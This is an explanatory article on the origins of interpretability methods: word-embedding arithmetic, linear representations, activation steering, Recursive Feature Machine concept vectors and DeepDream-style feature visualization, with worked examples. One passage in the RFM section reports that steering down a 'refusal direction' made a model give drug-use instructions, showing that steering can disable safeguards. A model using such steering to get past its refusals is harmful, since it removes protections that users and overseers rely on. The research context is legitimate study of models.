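# Interpretability methods that began in capability research or other machine-learning work

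## What counts as an interpretability method, and what counts as its origin

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. This is hard to tell because engineers choose the data and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of unlabeled numbers inside the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

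Several methods that researchers now use to study the inside of a neural network have roots in work with other aims, such as building better language models, recognizing images, or studying language or vision. Seven well-known cases are arithmetic on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), DeepDream and feature visualization, the sentiment neuron, linguistic probing of the language model BERT, sparse coding, chain of thought, and language models trained to describe the internal states of other models.

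The origins of interpretability methods matter when deciding where to put money and people. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems perform better at tasks, while dedicated safety work aims mainly to reduce harm from them. If capabilities research has produced most of the good interpretability tools, someone who wants safer AI might expect more to appear without special effort, but relying on that seems unwise if most of the tools came from deliberate attempts to understand AI systems.

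### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one extra number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

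Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give an example that a reader can work by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). Two neurons, h1 and h2, form the middle layer, and a single neuron, y, forms the output layer:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

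h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The word "activation" also covers the whole list of numbers that a layer produces, so the middle layer's activation for the input (1, 1) is (2, 1). The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 responds only when both are on. Neither gives the XOR answer alone, but h1 − 2h2 does in all four rows. The weights (1, −2) form a direction, which is a vector in the space of possible activations, usually a weighted combination of many neurons. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results.

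The middle layer also loses information. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the activation (1, 0), so you can't tell from the middle layer alone which input was on. But the middle layer makes the problem easier. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neural unit cannot compute XOR from the raw inputs, because no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. After the middle layer, a straight line does separate them. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a layer as forming a new representation of the input, and interpretability researchers try to read representations of this kind.

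So far, the only evidence for the account of h2 is a pattern in a table. An experimenter can test the account by running the network on (1, 1) and overwriting h2 with 0 partway through. If h2 holds the output down when both inputs are on, the output should rise, and it does, from 0 to 2. A causal test like this one changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Researchers call such a change steering when its purpose is to alter the model's behavior.

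Single neurons in large networks are often harder to interpret than directions, because many neurons respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Under this hypothesis, the distance along the direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of it to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Researchers have located and steered many concepts along single directions, but they have also found representations that no straight line captures. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, whether in one neuron or along a direction. In layers that use a ReLU, individual neurons have a special standing because the ReLU acts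 on each one separately. Other parts of a modern language model have no such step, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

### Gradients and language models

Jurafsky and Martin set the weights of the XOR network by hand. Real networks learn their weights through training, which starts from small random numbers and improves them a little at a time.

If the weight from h2 to the output were −1 instead of −2, the network would output 1 on the input (1, 1), where the right answer is 0. The square of that gap can serve as the measure of error, or loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is then 2, meaning that a small increase in the weight raises the loss by about twice as much. Training therefore lowers the weight. If it drops to −1.2 and the other weights stay the same, the output falls to 0.8. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives, one for every weight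 and bias in the network. An algorithm called backpropagation computes them by working backward from the output, multiplying derivatives along the way. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, then repeats with more examples. The same backward pass can also compute derivatives with respect to the input, so a researcher can find out how to alter a picture to make one neuron respond more, without changing the trained network.

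A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their draft textbook with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and predicts again.

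Training a model to predict the next token requires only a large amount of text. The model guesses each token, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To guess well, it has to learn more than grammar. A model that can complete "The square root of 4 is" or name the author of *A Room of One's Own* must have learned some arithmetic and some literary history, which it stores somewhere in its weights. Each token becomes an embedding, and the embeddings pass through many layers before the model makes a prediction. Almost all large language models now arrange these layers as a transformer, a design originally built for machine translation. One such model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights and biases and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so it is far too large for anyone to find the pattern by listing its neurons in a table.

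### What counts as a method

An interpretability method is a procedure that uses a trained model's internal states, weights or written reasoning to learn what the model represents or how it reaches its output. Scoring a model's answers to questions doesn't count, because it tests only what the model does.

Many specialists use a narrower category, which they call mechanistic interpretability. For Barez and colleagues, mechanistic work must examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition, set out in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), admits only explanations that concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. Usage is looser than either definition, and in *Mechanistic?* (2024) Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of the word in use,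 one of which classifies papers by their authors' community, whatever the method. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

The strict definitions are good standards of evidence, but they are poor criteria for deciding what a history should include. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether some property is readable from them. A plain probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so it fails the causal requirement until a researcher intervenes along the direction it found. A history that used the strict test would therefore exclude probes when they were invented and include them only some years later. The classification of probing has also changed. It existed long before mechanistic interpretability,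 and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how researchers in the newer field adopted it and now often class it as mechanistic.

Written reasoning differs from the other items in the wide definition because it is text that the model outputs. The case for including it is that a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own earlier words, so the steps it writes down become input to the answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists reading this text alongside probing and steering as the simple things to try first. The team acknowledges that its approach is broader than classic mechanistic interpretability and says it does not much mind what people call it. How far the text reflects the computation behind the answer is a separate, difficult question.

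A method also differs from a finding. "The neuron h2 responds only when both inputs are on" is a finding about one network. If someone trained a second network on XOR from a different random start, its neurons might split the computation differently. The method behind the finding was to run every input, record the activations, look for a pattern and then overwrite the neuron to check, which works on any network small enough to allow it. Early research on language networks produced many findings. Barez and colleagues recall that Andrej Karpathy and others, inspecting neurons by hand in the mid-2010s, found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues introduced a systematic way to find such neurons. They trained a probe for a concept and used the probe's weights to pick out the neurons that carried it. Both count as progress, but only the second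 gave other people a procedure to run on their own models. "This network has a sentiment unit" is likewise a finding, and it takes further work to say which method, if any, came out of it.

### Where a method comes from

A method's "origin" can mean the purpose its inventors stated, the source of its mathematics, or the people who adapted it into a tool for interpreting models.

Backpropagation shows how widely the answers can differ. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought it to wide attention in 1986. Bau (2024) writes in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* that they were looking for a plausible model of the human brain and wanted to know whether such a model could learn sensible solutions from data alone. Their algorithm applies the chain rule of calculus and turned out to be a version of a more general technique, backward differentiation. They also trained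 a network to tell symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, studied its weights and concluded that it had learned a correct procedure they could understand. Decades later, other researchers used gradients to mark which pixels of a photograph most affect a classifier's output. By then nearly all capabilities research also relied on backpropagation, so whether it "came from" capabilities or from understanding depends on which year one considers.

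The mathematics behind a method is often much older than its use in interpretability. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, to see how a small recurrent network's internal state changed as it read a sentence.

The easiest part of a method's origin to get wrong is who first turned a technique into an interpretability method. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models in parallel. One was made up of academics in natural language processing. The other was newer, included many people drawn in by worry about catastrophic risk, and shared most of its work on blogs and forums until mid-2023. The academics complained repeatedly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. In one popular guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022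 paper, though two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The label "mechanistic" is also an unreliable guide to origin, because grants and student interest have gone to work that carries it, and academics who had long done similar research began to use it too.

Four motives lie behind the stated aims. The first is to improve performance on a task, as with the transformer and translation. The second is curiosity about how networks work, which Barez and colleagues defend as a reason in itself. They argue that researchers can record and alter every internal state of a network, which they can't do with a brain, and that a network that has mastered chess or Go may contain knowledge that people lack. The third is to answer questions in another science. Linguists want to know what a learner can pick up from text alone, and neuroscientists want models of the brain. Network analysis also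 borrows from neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists the tuning curve, a chart of how a neuron's response changes as the experimenter varies a stimulus, among the tools of network analysis. The fourth motive is safety, the hope of detecting or preventing harmful behaviour.

One project can have several of these at once. The Google DeepMind team says its priority is for advanced AI to go well, but it also sets aside time for exploratory work driven by curiosity, provided that work later succeeds on a concrete task. The distinction between curiosity and safety still matters. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person argued that important science usually comes from open-ended curiosity, and another replied that the same curiosity had driven much of AI's progress and the present danger that came with it.

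A paper's stated aims are imperfect evidence of a method's origin, because a paper written for a translation conference will lead with translation scores even if its authors had other aims. They are still better evidence than hindsight, because people looking back tend to classify all work without a safety motive as capabilities research. Some of the most familiar methods, including probing, do not belong in that category. Researchers in natural language processing developed probing to analyse what networks represent about language, not to raise scores, and it was a tool for understanding models before the safety community took it up.

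## Word-embedding arithmetic: from language modelling to directions that carry meaning

Word-embedding arithmetic has a stronger claim than probing to have come from capabilities research, because it began with word representations that were a by-product of training models to predict text. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) at Microsoft Research studied what information the input weights of a recurrent language model captured. This kind of network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a hidden layer.

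The input layer has one unit for every word in the vocabulary. The current word's unit is 1 and all the others are 0, so multiplying the input by the weight matrix U simply picks out one column of U. That column is the word's embedding. The hidden layer then combines it with the summary from the previous step:

s(t) = f(U·w(t) + W·s(t−1))

Here w(t) is the input, s(t) is the summary, W is a second weight matrix, and f maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. An output layer turns s(t) into a probability for every possible next word. Backpropagation adjusts U and the other weights to make the training text as probable as possible, without any labels for grammar or meaning.

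Such vectors were already useful to engineers. Similar words tend to get similar vectors, so what the model learns from a sentence about one word carries over to words like it, and other groups had reused the vectors to improve unrelated language systems. Mikolov and his co-authors noticed a more specific pattern, in which subtracting the vector for "apples" from the vector for "apple" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "cars" from "car".

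### The vector offset method

If every pair of words in a given relation differs by the same vector, subtraction and addition can answer analogy questions. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the method scales all the vectors to length 1 and computes

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

It then looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

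The question "man is to woman as king is to what?" can be worked through using a vocabulary of five words with made-up vectors. Each vector has length 9, so scaling them all to length 1 would not change the ranking. The sum y is (4, 4, 7) − (4, 1, 8) + (8, 1, 4) = (8, 4, 3).

| Word | Vector | Similarity to y | Similarity to "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (4, 1, 8) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| woman | (4, 4, 7) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
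| king | (8, 1, 4) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| queen | (6, 3, 6) | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| apple | (−4, 8, 1) | 0.04 | −0.25 |

The closest word is "king", which is already in the question, and "queen" comes second. The method therefore returns "queen" only if a rule bars the question words from being answers. Real word vectors have the same problem.

To test the method, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Their best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each and combined several models, scored 39.6%. Guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that makes word vectors by compressing a large table of word counts, scored 16.5% at best when trained on the same 320 million words of broadcast news. Part of that gap comes from the size of the vectors. With 320 numbers per word, the recurrent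 model scored 28.5% and LSA scored 16.5%. With 80 numbers per word, the recurrent model scored 16.2%, no better than LSA's best result. The method did far better on verbs (62.2%) than on adjectives (23.9%).

Vectors from a different neural model, by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, scored about 5% on a reduced version of the test. They were trained on less text, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the result suggests that training a network on language doesn't always produce neat offsets.

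The other test came from SemEval-2012, a public competition in language processing. Given a few example pairs such as clothing and shirt, a system had to rank other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they showed the same relation. Averaged over 69 relations, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.275 for the recurrent model's vectors and 0.230 for the best earlier system. Both figures are low, but nobody had tuned the vectors for the task. Mikolov and his co-authors called their results "byproducts of an unsupervised maximum likelihood training criterion".

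The model came from capabilities research, but researchers who studied its weights were already trying to find out what a trained network had learned.

### word2vec, and what came before it

The offsets began as a by-product, but Mikolov, who had moved to Google, soon set out with Corrado and colleagues to maximize the accuracy of the vector arithmetic (*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, 2013). The resulting software, word2vec, uses two simple designs. One averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. The other, skip-gram, takes a single word and predicts its neighbours. Both leave out the non-linear hidden layer, which had taken much of the computing time.

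Google's researchers wrote a new test of 19,544 questions that covered facts (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) as well as word forms. With the same training text and 640 numbers per word, the recurrent model got 9% of the factual questions right and skip-gram got 55%. On word forms, the scores were 36% and 59%. The recurrent model had taken about eight weeks to train on one processor. The researchers hoped that better vectors would help with machine translation, search and question answering, so they turned a discovery about what a model had learned into a benchmark for improving vectors.

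Both the arithmetic and the interest in it had precedents. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in distributional semantics, who study a word's meaning through the contexts it appears in, had introduced such methods some years earlier. Those researchers applied the methods to vectors from LSA and other ways of compressing tables of word counts. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec implicitly does a similar kind of compression. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also noted a resemblance to Peter Turney's 2012 model of relational similarity. Word2vec added speed, scale and a memorable example, and interest in interpreting word vectors grew rapidly after its release.

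### What the analogy scores measured

The word2vec paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search excludes the words in the question. According to *Sentence Analogies* (2020), this rule drastically improves scores on standard analogy tests. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reports that without it, the answer is usually the word the arithmetic started from. The offset is too short to move the sum from "king" to a point nearer another word.

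Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, explained why the rule can make a method look better than it is. If "man" and "woman" have very similar vectors, the difference between them is small and y is close to "king". Once "king" is excluded, the answer may just be the word nearest to "king". In the made-up example above, "queen" is already the closest word to "king", at 0.93, and adding the offset lowers its score slightly, to 0.92. A plain search for neighbours would have found the same answer without the arithmetic. Linzen suggested running each question backwards as a check, because a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions.

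Analogy scores also depend on the choice of questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GloVe, another popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one called BATS. So the claim that word vectors encode relations as offsets was false for many relations, though true for some.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two further objections that go beyond the scoring. First, a word's frequency strongly influences where its vector lies, so two words can be close together without being close in meaning. The vectors also crowd into some directions and leave others nearly empty. Second, a pattern among the vectors may have no effect on what a model does. By 2016, critics had noticed that some interesting properties of word embeddings were unrelated to how well systems built on them performed. Mikolov,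 Yih and Zweig had found a correlation by comparing vectors with one another. It needed a causal test, but they never altered a vector inside the running language model to see whether the model's predictions changed.

### From word offsets to a general hypothesis

Image generators, which turn a list of numbers into a picture, offered an early way to run that test. By 2016, researchers had found that shifting the list along a certain direction could make faces smile. The direction therefore affects the output as well as describing how the numbers are arranged.

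The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to concepts in general. Lee and colleagues trace its current wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. By the survey's count, two papers used the name that year and 447 did in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

The hypothesis has a strong form, that networks represent all features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some features that way. The strong form is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some small recurrent networks use onion-like layers to store a word's position in a sequence. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can reply that any nonlinear feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify its model, layer, feature and data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group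 Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

A small model trained on moves in the board game Othello shows how much the definition of a feature matters. Linear probes on the model's activations could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" versus "your piece", accuracy reached 99%. The model had a nearly perfect linear representation of the board, but the first probes did poorly because they were trained to predict colour.

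Studies of gender and bias raise a similar difficulty. Kiho Park and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Researchers at Anthropic found a gender-bias feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet using sentences such as one beginning "I asked the nurse a question". A direction that turns "king" into "queen" may have little to do with what a model assumes about nurses, so researchers can't assume that a direction found from word pairs will help them measure or reduce bias.

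Word frequency may also explain when directions form. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that the link from a subject to a related object tends to be linear when the two often appear together in the training text. The link from a country to its capital is linear, but the link from a company to its chief executive is not, even though the models know both kinds of fact. It is not yet known whether frequency causes the difference.

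*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a layer can hold can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers can read those features only by linear operations. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore have room for a separate direction for every concept, though the result doesn't show that any model stores its knowledge this way.

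Lee and colleagues add that many papers on the hypothesis do not clearly distinguish between a feature that can be read along a direction and one that the network uses.

### Steering vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, moved the arithmetic inside a working language model. They list word2vec's analogies and the smile direction among the precedents. Their method, Activation Addition, starts with two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each and records the activations that enter a chosen layer, h₊ and h₋. The model then runs on a new prompt, whose activations at that layer are h, and the experimenter replaces h with

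h + c·(h₊ − h₋)

and lets the run continue. When the multiplier c is 1 this is the offset formula again, with the activations for whole prompts in place of word vectors. There is no search for a nearest word at the end, because the remaining layers turn the altered activations into text. That also removes the problem of excluded answers.

Their most thorough experiment used GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "weddings" and those for a blank prompt. The team took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and compared how well the model predicted their sentences with and without the vector. Steering improved its predictions of wedding-related text and left its predictions of other text about as good as before. The individual tokens that gained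 most in probability were mainly about weddings, while those that lost probability had no common theme.

The team then had the model generate text with the vector added at one layer at a time, and checked whether the text contained wedding-related words. Steering worked even at the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6 and then weakened. At the best layer, more than 90% of the texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. In a test for side effects on 29,774 factual sentences, steering barely changed how often the model ranked the right answer near the top.

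This is a causal test, and it answers the complaint that geometry need not affect behaviour, at least for this direction in this model. The measure is crude, since a text can contain the word "bride" and still make little sense. Turner and colleagues' best-known example turned "I hate you because" into a declaration of love, but they showed the most striking of three attempts. Steering also makes text less fluent. When Meta's OPT model continued positive film reviews, the continuation was negative 17.5% of the time without steering and 43.2% with it, but the disfluency score rose from about 9 to 24. A rival technique reached 63.1% but reduced fluency even more. The user also has to choose a layer and a multiplier, and Turner and colleagues concede that prompting requires fewer resources and is more flexible.

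Steering vectors have roots in both safety research and other machine-learning work. The name goes back to Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model produce particular sentences. Turner's group included a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and hoped for progress on safety, but their paper opens with the aim of drawing out abilities that prompts fail to reach. By this stage, researchers were using the same subtraction for both safety and capability work.

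### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a much larger search for such directions, by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. They searched several language models for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places and the personas of famous people. They used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which three of the four had helped develop for another purpose. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

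RFMs come from learning theory, the mathematical study of how training works. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, asked how a network comes to rely on some parts of its input and ignore the rest. They proposed that, in each layer of a trained network,

WᵀW ∝ the average of ∇f(h)·∇f(h)ᵀ over the training examples

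Here W is the layer's weight matrix, h is the input to that layer, and ∇f(h) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to h. The left side measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input, and the right side measures how much each direction affects the output. Statisticians had long used a matrix like the one on the right, the average gradient outer product, to find the variables that matter in a regression. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved their claim for several simplified cases. In networks trained on 121 sets of tabular data, the two sides had a median correlation above 0.85.

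The method multiplies each gradient by itself, as an outer product, before averaging so that effects with opposite signs don't cancel. Suppose a predictor with two inputs has the gradient (3, 1) at one example and (−3, 1) at another. The plain average is (0, 1), which makes the first input look irrelevant. The average outer product is a matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches most, is (1, 0), which correctly corresponds to the first input, the one with the larger effect at both examples.

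Any predictor with gradients has such a matrix, so the researchers tried it on kernel machines, an older kind of model that labels a new example according to its similarity to the training examples. The similarity measure is normally fixed. An RFM fits the kernel machine, computes the matrix, uses it to give more weight to differences in the directions that affect the prediction, and then repeats the process. On the 121 datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best of 179 earlier methods and 79.4% for a neural network. The RFMs took 40 minutes, and the neural networks took five hours.

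This origin doesn't fit neatly into either capabilities research or dedicated safety work. The 2022 paper gives both performance and interpretability as reasons for the research, and it spends about as much space on benchmark scores as on what networks learn. It also shows that an image classifier that seemed to detect lipstick was relying mostly on the eyes. Swapping the eyes in the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 27 points, while swapping the lips lowered it by fewer than four. When a version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024, UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* quoted Beaglehole on the motive: "We are trying to understand neural networks from first principles." The funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, which supports basic research in mathematics and science.

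After the algorithm had worked well at finding features in general, the team wondered whether it could find concepts in language models, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find a "conspiracy theorist" direction, they would collect 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, record the model's activations, and train an RFM at each layer to tell the two groups apart. The top eigenvector of the final matrix becomes the concept vector for that layer. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses RFMs as one method among several, orients it towards the examples that contain the concept. Steering then works much as in Activation Addition, except that it adds vectors at every layer. With the conspiracy direction turned up, a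 model explained a famous photograph of the Earth as part of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat. Turning down the refusal direction made a model give instructions for using cocaine, so the method can also break a model's safeguards.

A much simpler method subtracts the average activation for prompts without the concept from the average for prompts with it, which is close to what Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did with words. How much RFMs improve on simpler methods depends on the task. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the 2026 paper, compared five ways of finding a direction that makes a model rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. RFMs did best, and the difference of averages did worse than the methods based on regression. For translation between human languages, all five did about equally well. In detecting false statements on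 one standard test, RFMs reached 93.8% accuracy and logistic regression 93.5%, but the gap was wider on a harder test (68.4% against 61.4%).

In language models, the direction that best separates two groups of activations often also works for moving activations from one group to the other. Two groups can easily lie so that this direction is useless for moving between them, and Beaglehole and colleagues say in the same paper that why it so often works is an open question. For example, English and Chinese use different characters, so a direction that separates them could have reflected only that difference. Adding it to the activations might then have produced gibberish, but it makes the model answer in Chinese.

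## DeepDream and feature visualization

Unlike steering, which changes a network's activations partway through a run, activation maximization changes only the input. It searches for an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. A variant called DeepDream became famous in 2015, when photographs it had altered to include dogs' heads spread across social media. Researchers usually call the technique feature visualization when they use it to study networks.

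### Changing the picture and keeping the weights

Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to find out how each pixel affects the neuron. For an image classifier, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wrote the objective as

maximize S(x) − λ‖x‖²

Here x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the number to raise, in their case the classifier's score for one class. The penalty ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets its weight. A pixel value of 0 means average brightness, and negative values are darker. The penalty keeps the pixel values from becoming extreme.

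The search is a short loop:

1. Start from a blank image or random noise.
2. Run the network on the image.
3. Work backward to get the derivative of the objective with respect to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat until the objective stops rising by much.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a on the left and b on the right, and a neuron's activation is 4a − 2b. With λ = 1, the objective is 4a − 2b − (a² + b²), and its derivatives are 4 − 2a and −2 − 2b. With a step size of 0.25, the search runs as follows.

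| Step | Image (a, b) | Derivatives | Activation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.75) | (1, −0.5) | 7.5 | 4.69 |
| 3 | (1.75, −0.875) | (0.5, −0.25) | 8.75 | 4.92 |

The image approaches (2, −1), a bright pixel beside a dim one. Without the penalty, every step would add another (1, −0.5) and the search would never converge. The final image is the neuron's weights, (4, −2), divided by two, so for a neuron this simple you could read the weights instead of searching. The search is useful for a neuron several layers up, which has no such list of weights for the pixels.

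DeepDream starts from a photograph and changes it to increase the activations of a whole layer. It maximizes the sum of the squares of those activations. The derivative of a squared activation h² is 2h, so strongly active neurons get a larger push than weakly active ones, and inactive neurons get none.

For the two-pixel image, suppose one neuron computes ReLU(a − b), another computes ReLU(b − a), and the "photograph" is (0.2, 0.1). The first neuron's activation is 0.1 and the second's is 0. With a step size of 0.5, the image becomes (0.3, 0) and then (0.6, −0.3), and the first neuron's activation rises to 0.3 and then 0.9. If the photograph were (0.1, 0.2), the same loop would brighten the right-hand pixel instead. In a large network, a cloud that slightly resembles a bird weakly activates neurons that respond to birds, and after enough steps a detailed bird appears in the sky.

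### Earlier attempts to see inside image networks

Activation maximization is six years older than DeepDream. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal named it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They wanted to help researchers understand how and why deep networks work, and they compared their approach to how neuroscientists study single neurons. The alternative was to find the training images that excite a unit most, but they would then have to decide how many images to keep and work out what those images had in common.

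They tested the method on two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of nature photographs 12 pixels wide. Instead of using a penalty, they rescaled the image after every step to the average size of a training example. Nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same picture, and a picture made for one unit generally did not excite the others much. Some units in the third layer produced shapes like digits, and others produced corners. With patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer led to a single picture.

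Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford extended the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Their network had been trained to sort 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They maximized a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the search can raise the probability just by making the other classes less likely.

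In the same year, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University had the more practical aim of building better networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they argued that without knowing why these networks work, improving them is trial and error. They used a "deconvnet", which Zeiler and others had proposed in 2011 for learning from unlabeled images. Starting with the network's activations for a real photograph, the method keeps one activation in a layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse down to the pixels. The result shows which structures in the photograph produced that activation.

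Zeiler and Fergus applied their visualization method to the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition and found faults in its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail with little in between. The second layer contained artifacts because the first moved its filters four pixels at a time. The researchers shrank the first-layer filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and halved the step to two pixels. The share of validation images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. A combination of six networks reached 14.8% on the test set, then the best published result on that dataset. Here an interpretability method improved a capability, whereas the usual account is that capability research produces interpretability methods.

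Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over parts of a photograph. When the square covered the region the deconvnet had highlighted, the activation dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the highlighted structure had caused the activation. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient of the activation.

A second Oxford project asked how much of a photograph survives in each layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took the activations Φ(x₀) that a photograph x₀ produces and searched for an image x that minimizes

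‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the new image's activations are from the original's. The second penalizes images that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ too much. Starting from noise, the search finds several images that produce nearly the same activations in the layer. The differences between these images are the information the layer has discarded. Several layers retained enough information to rebuild the photograph accurately. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that people were still designing image representations by experiment, without a good understanding of their properties.

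### DeepDream

Google hired Alexander Mordvintsev, a computer vision engineer, in Zurich and assigned him to SafeSearch, the team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev became preoccupied with why convolutional networks worked at all and what happened in their hidden layers. This was not part of his job, but Google let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects. He started from the Oxford papers. One night in May 2015 he woke up, wrote the code and posted some pictures on an internal website, and they spread quickly through the company.

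Erhan's group in 2009 and Simonyan's in 2013 had already held a network's connections fixed and let the image change, which Miller describes as Mordvintsev's great idea. Mordvintsev instead started from a photograph and amplified whatever a middle layer had already detected in it.

Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, "It all started as research for me." He said the night's experiment was an attempt at super-resolution, which means adding plausible detail to a real image. The network added a kind of detail he didn't expect, much of it dogs, because about 120 of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

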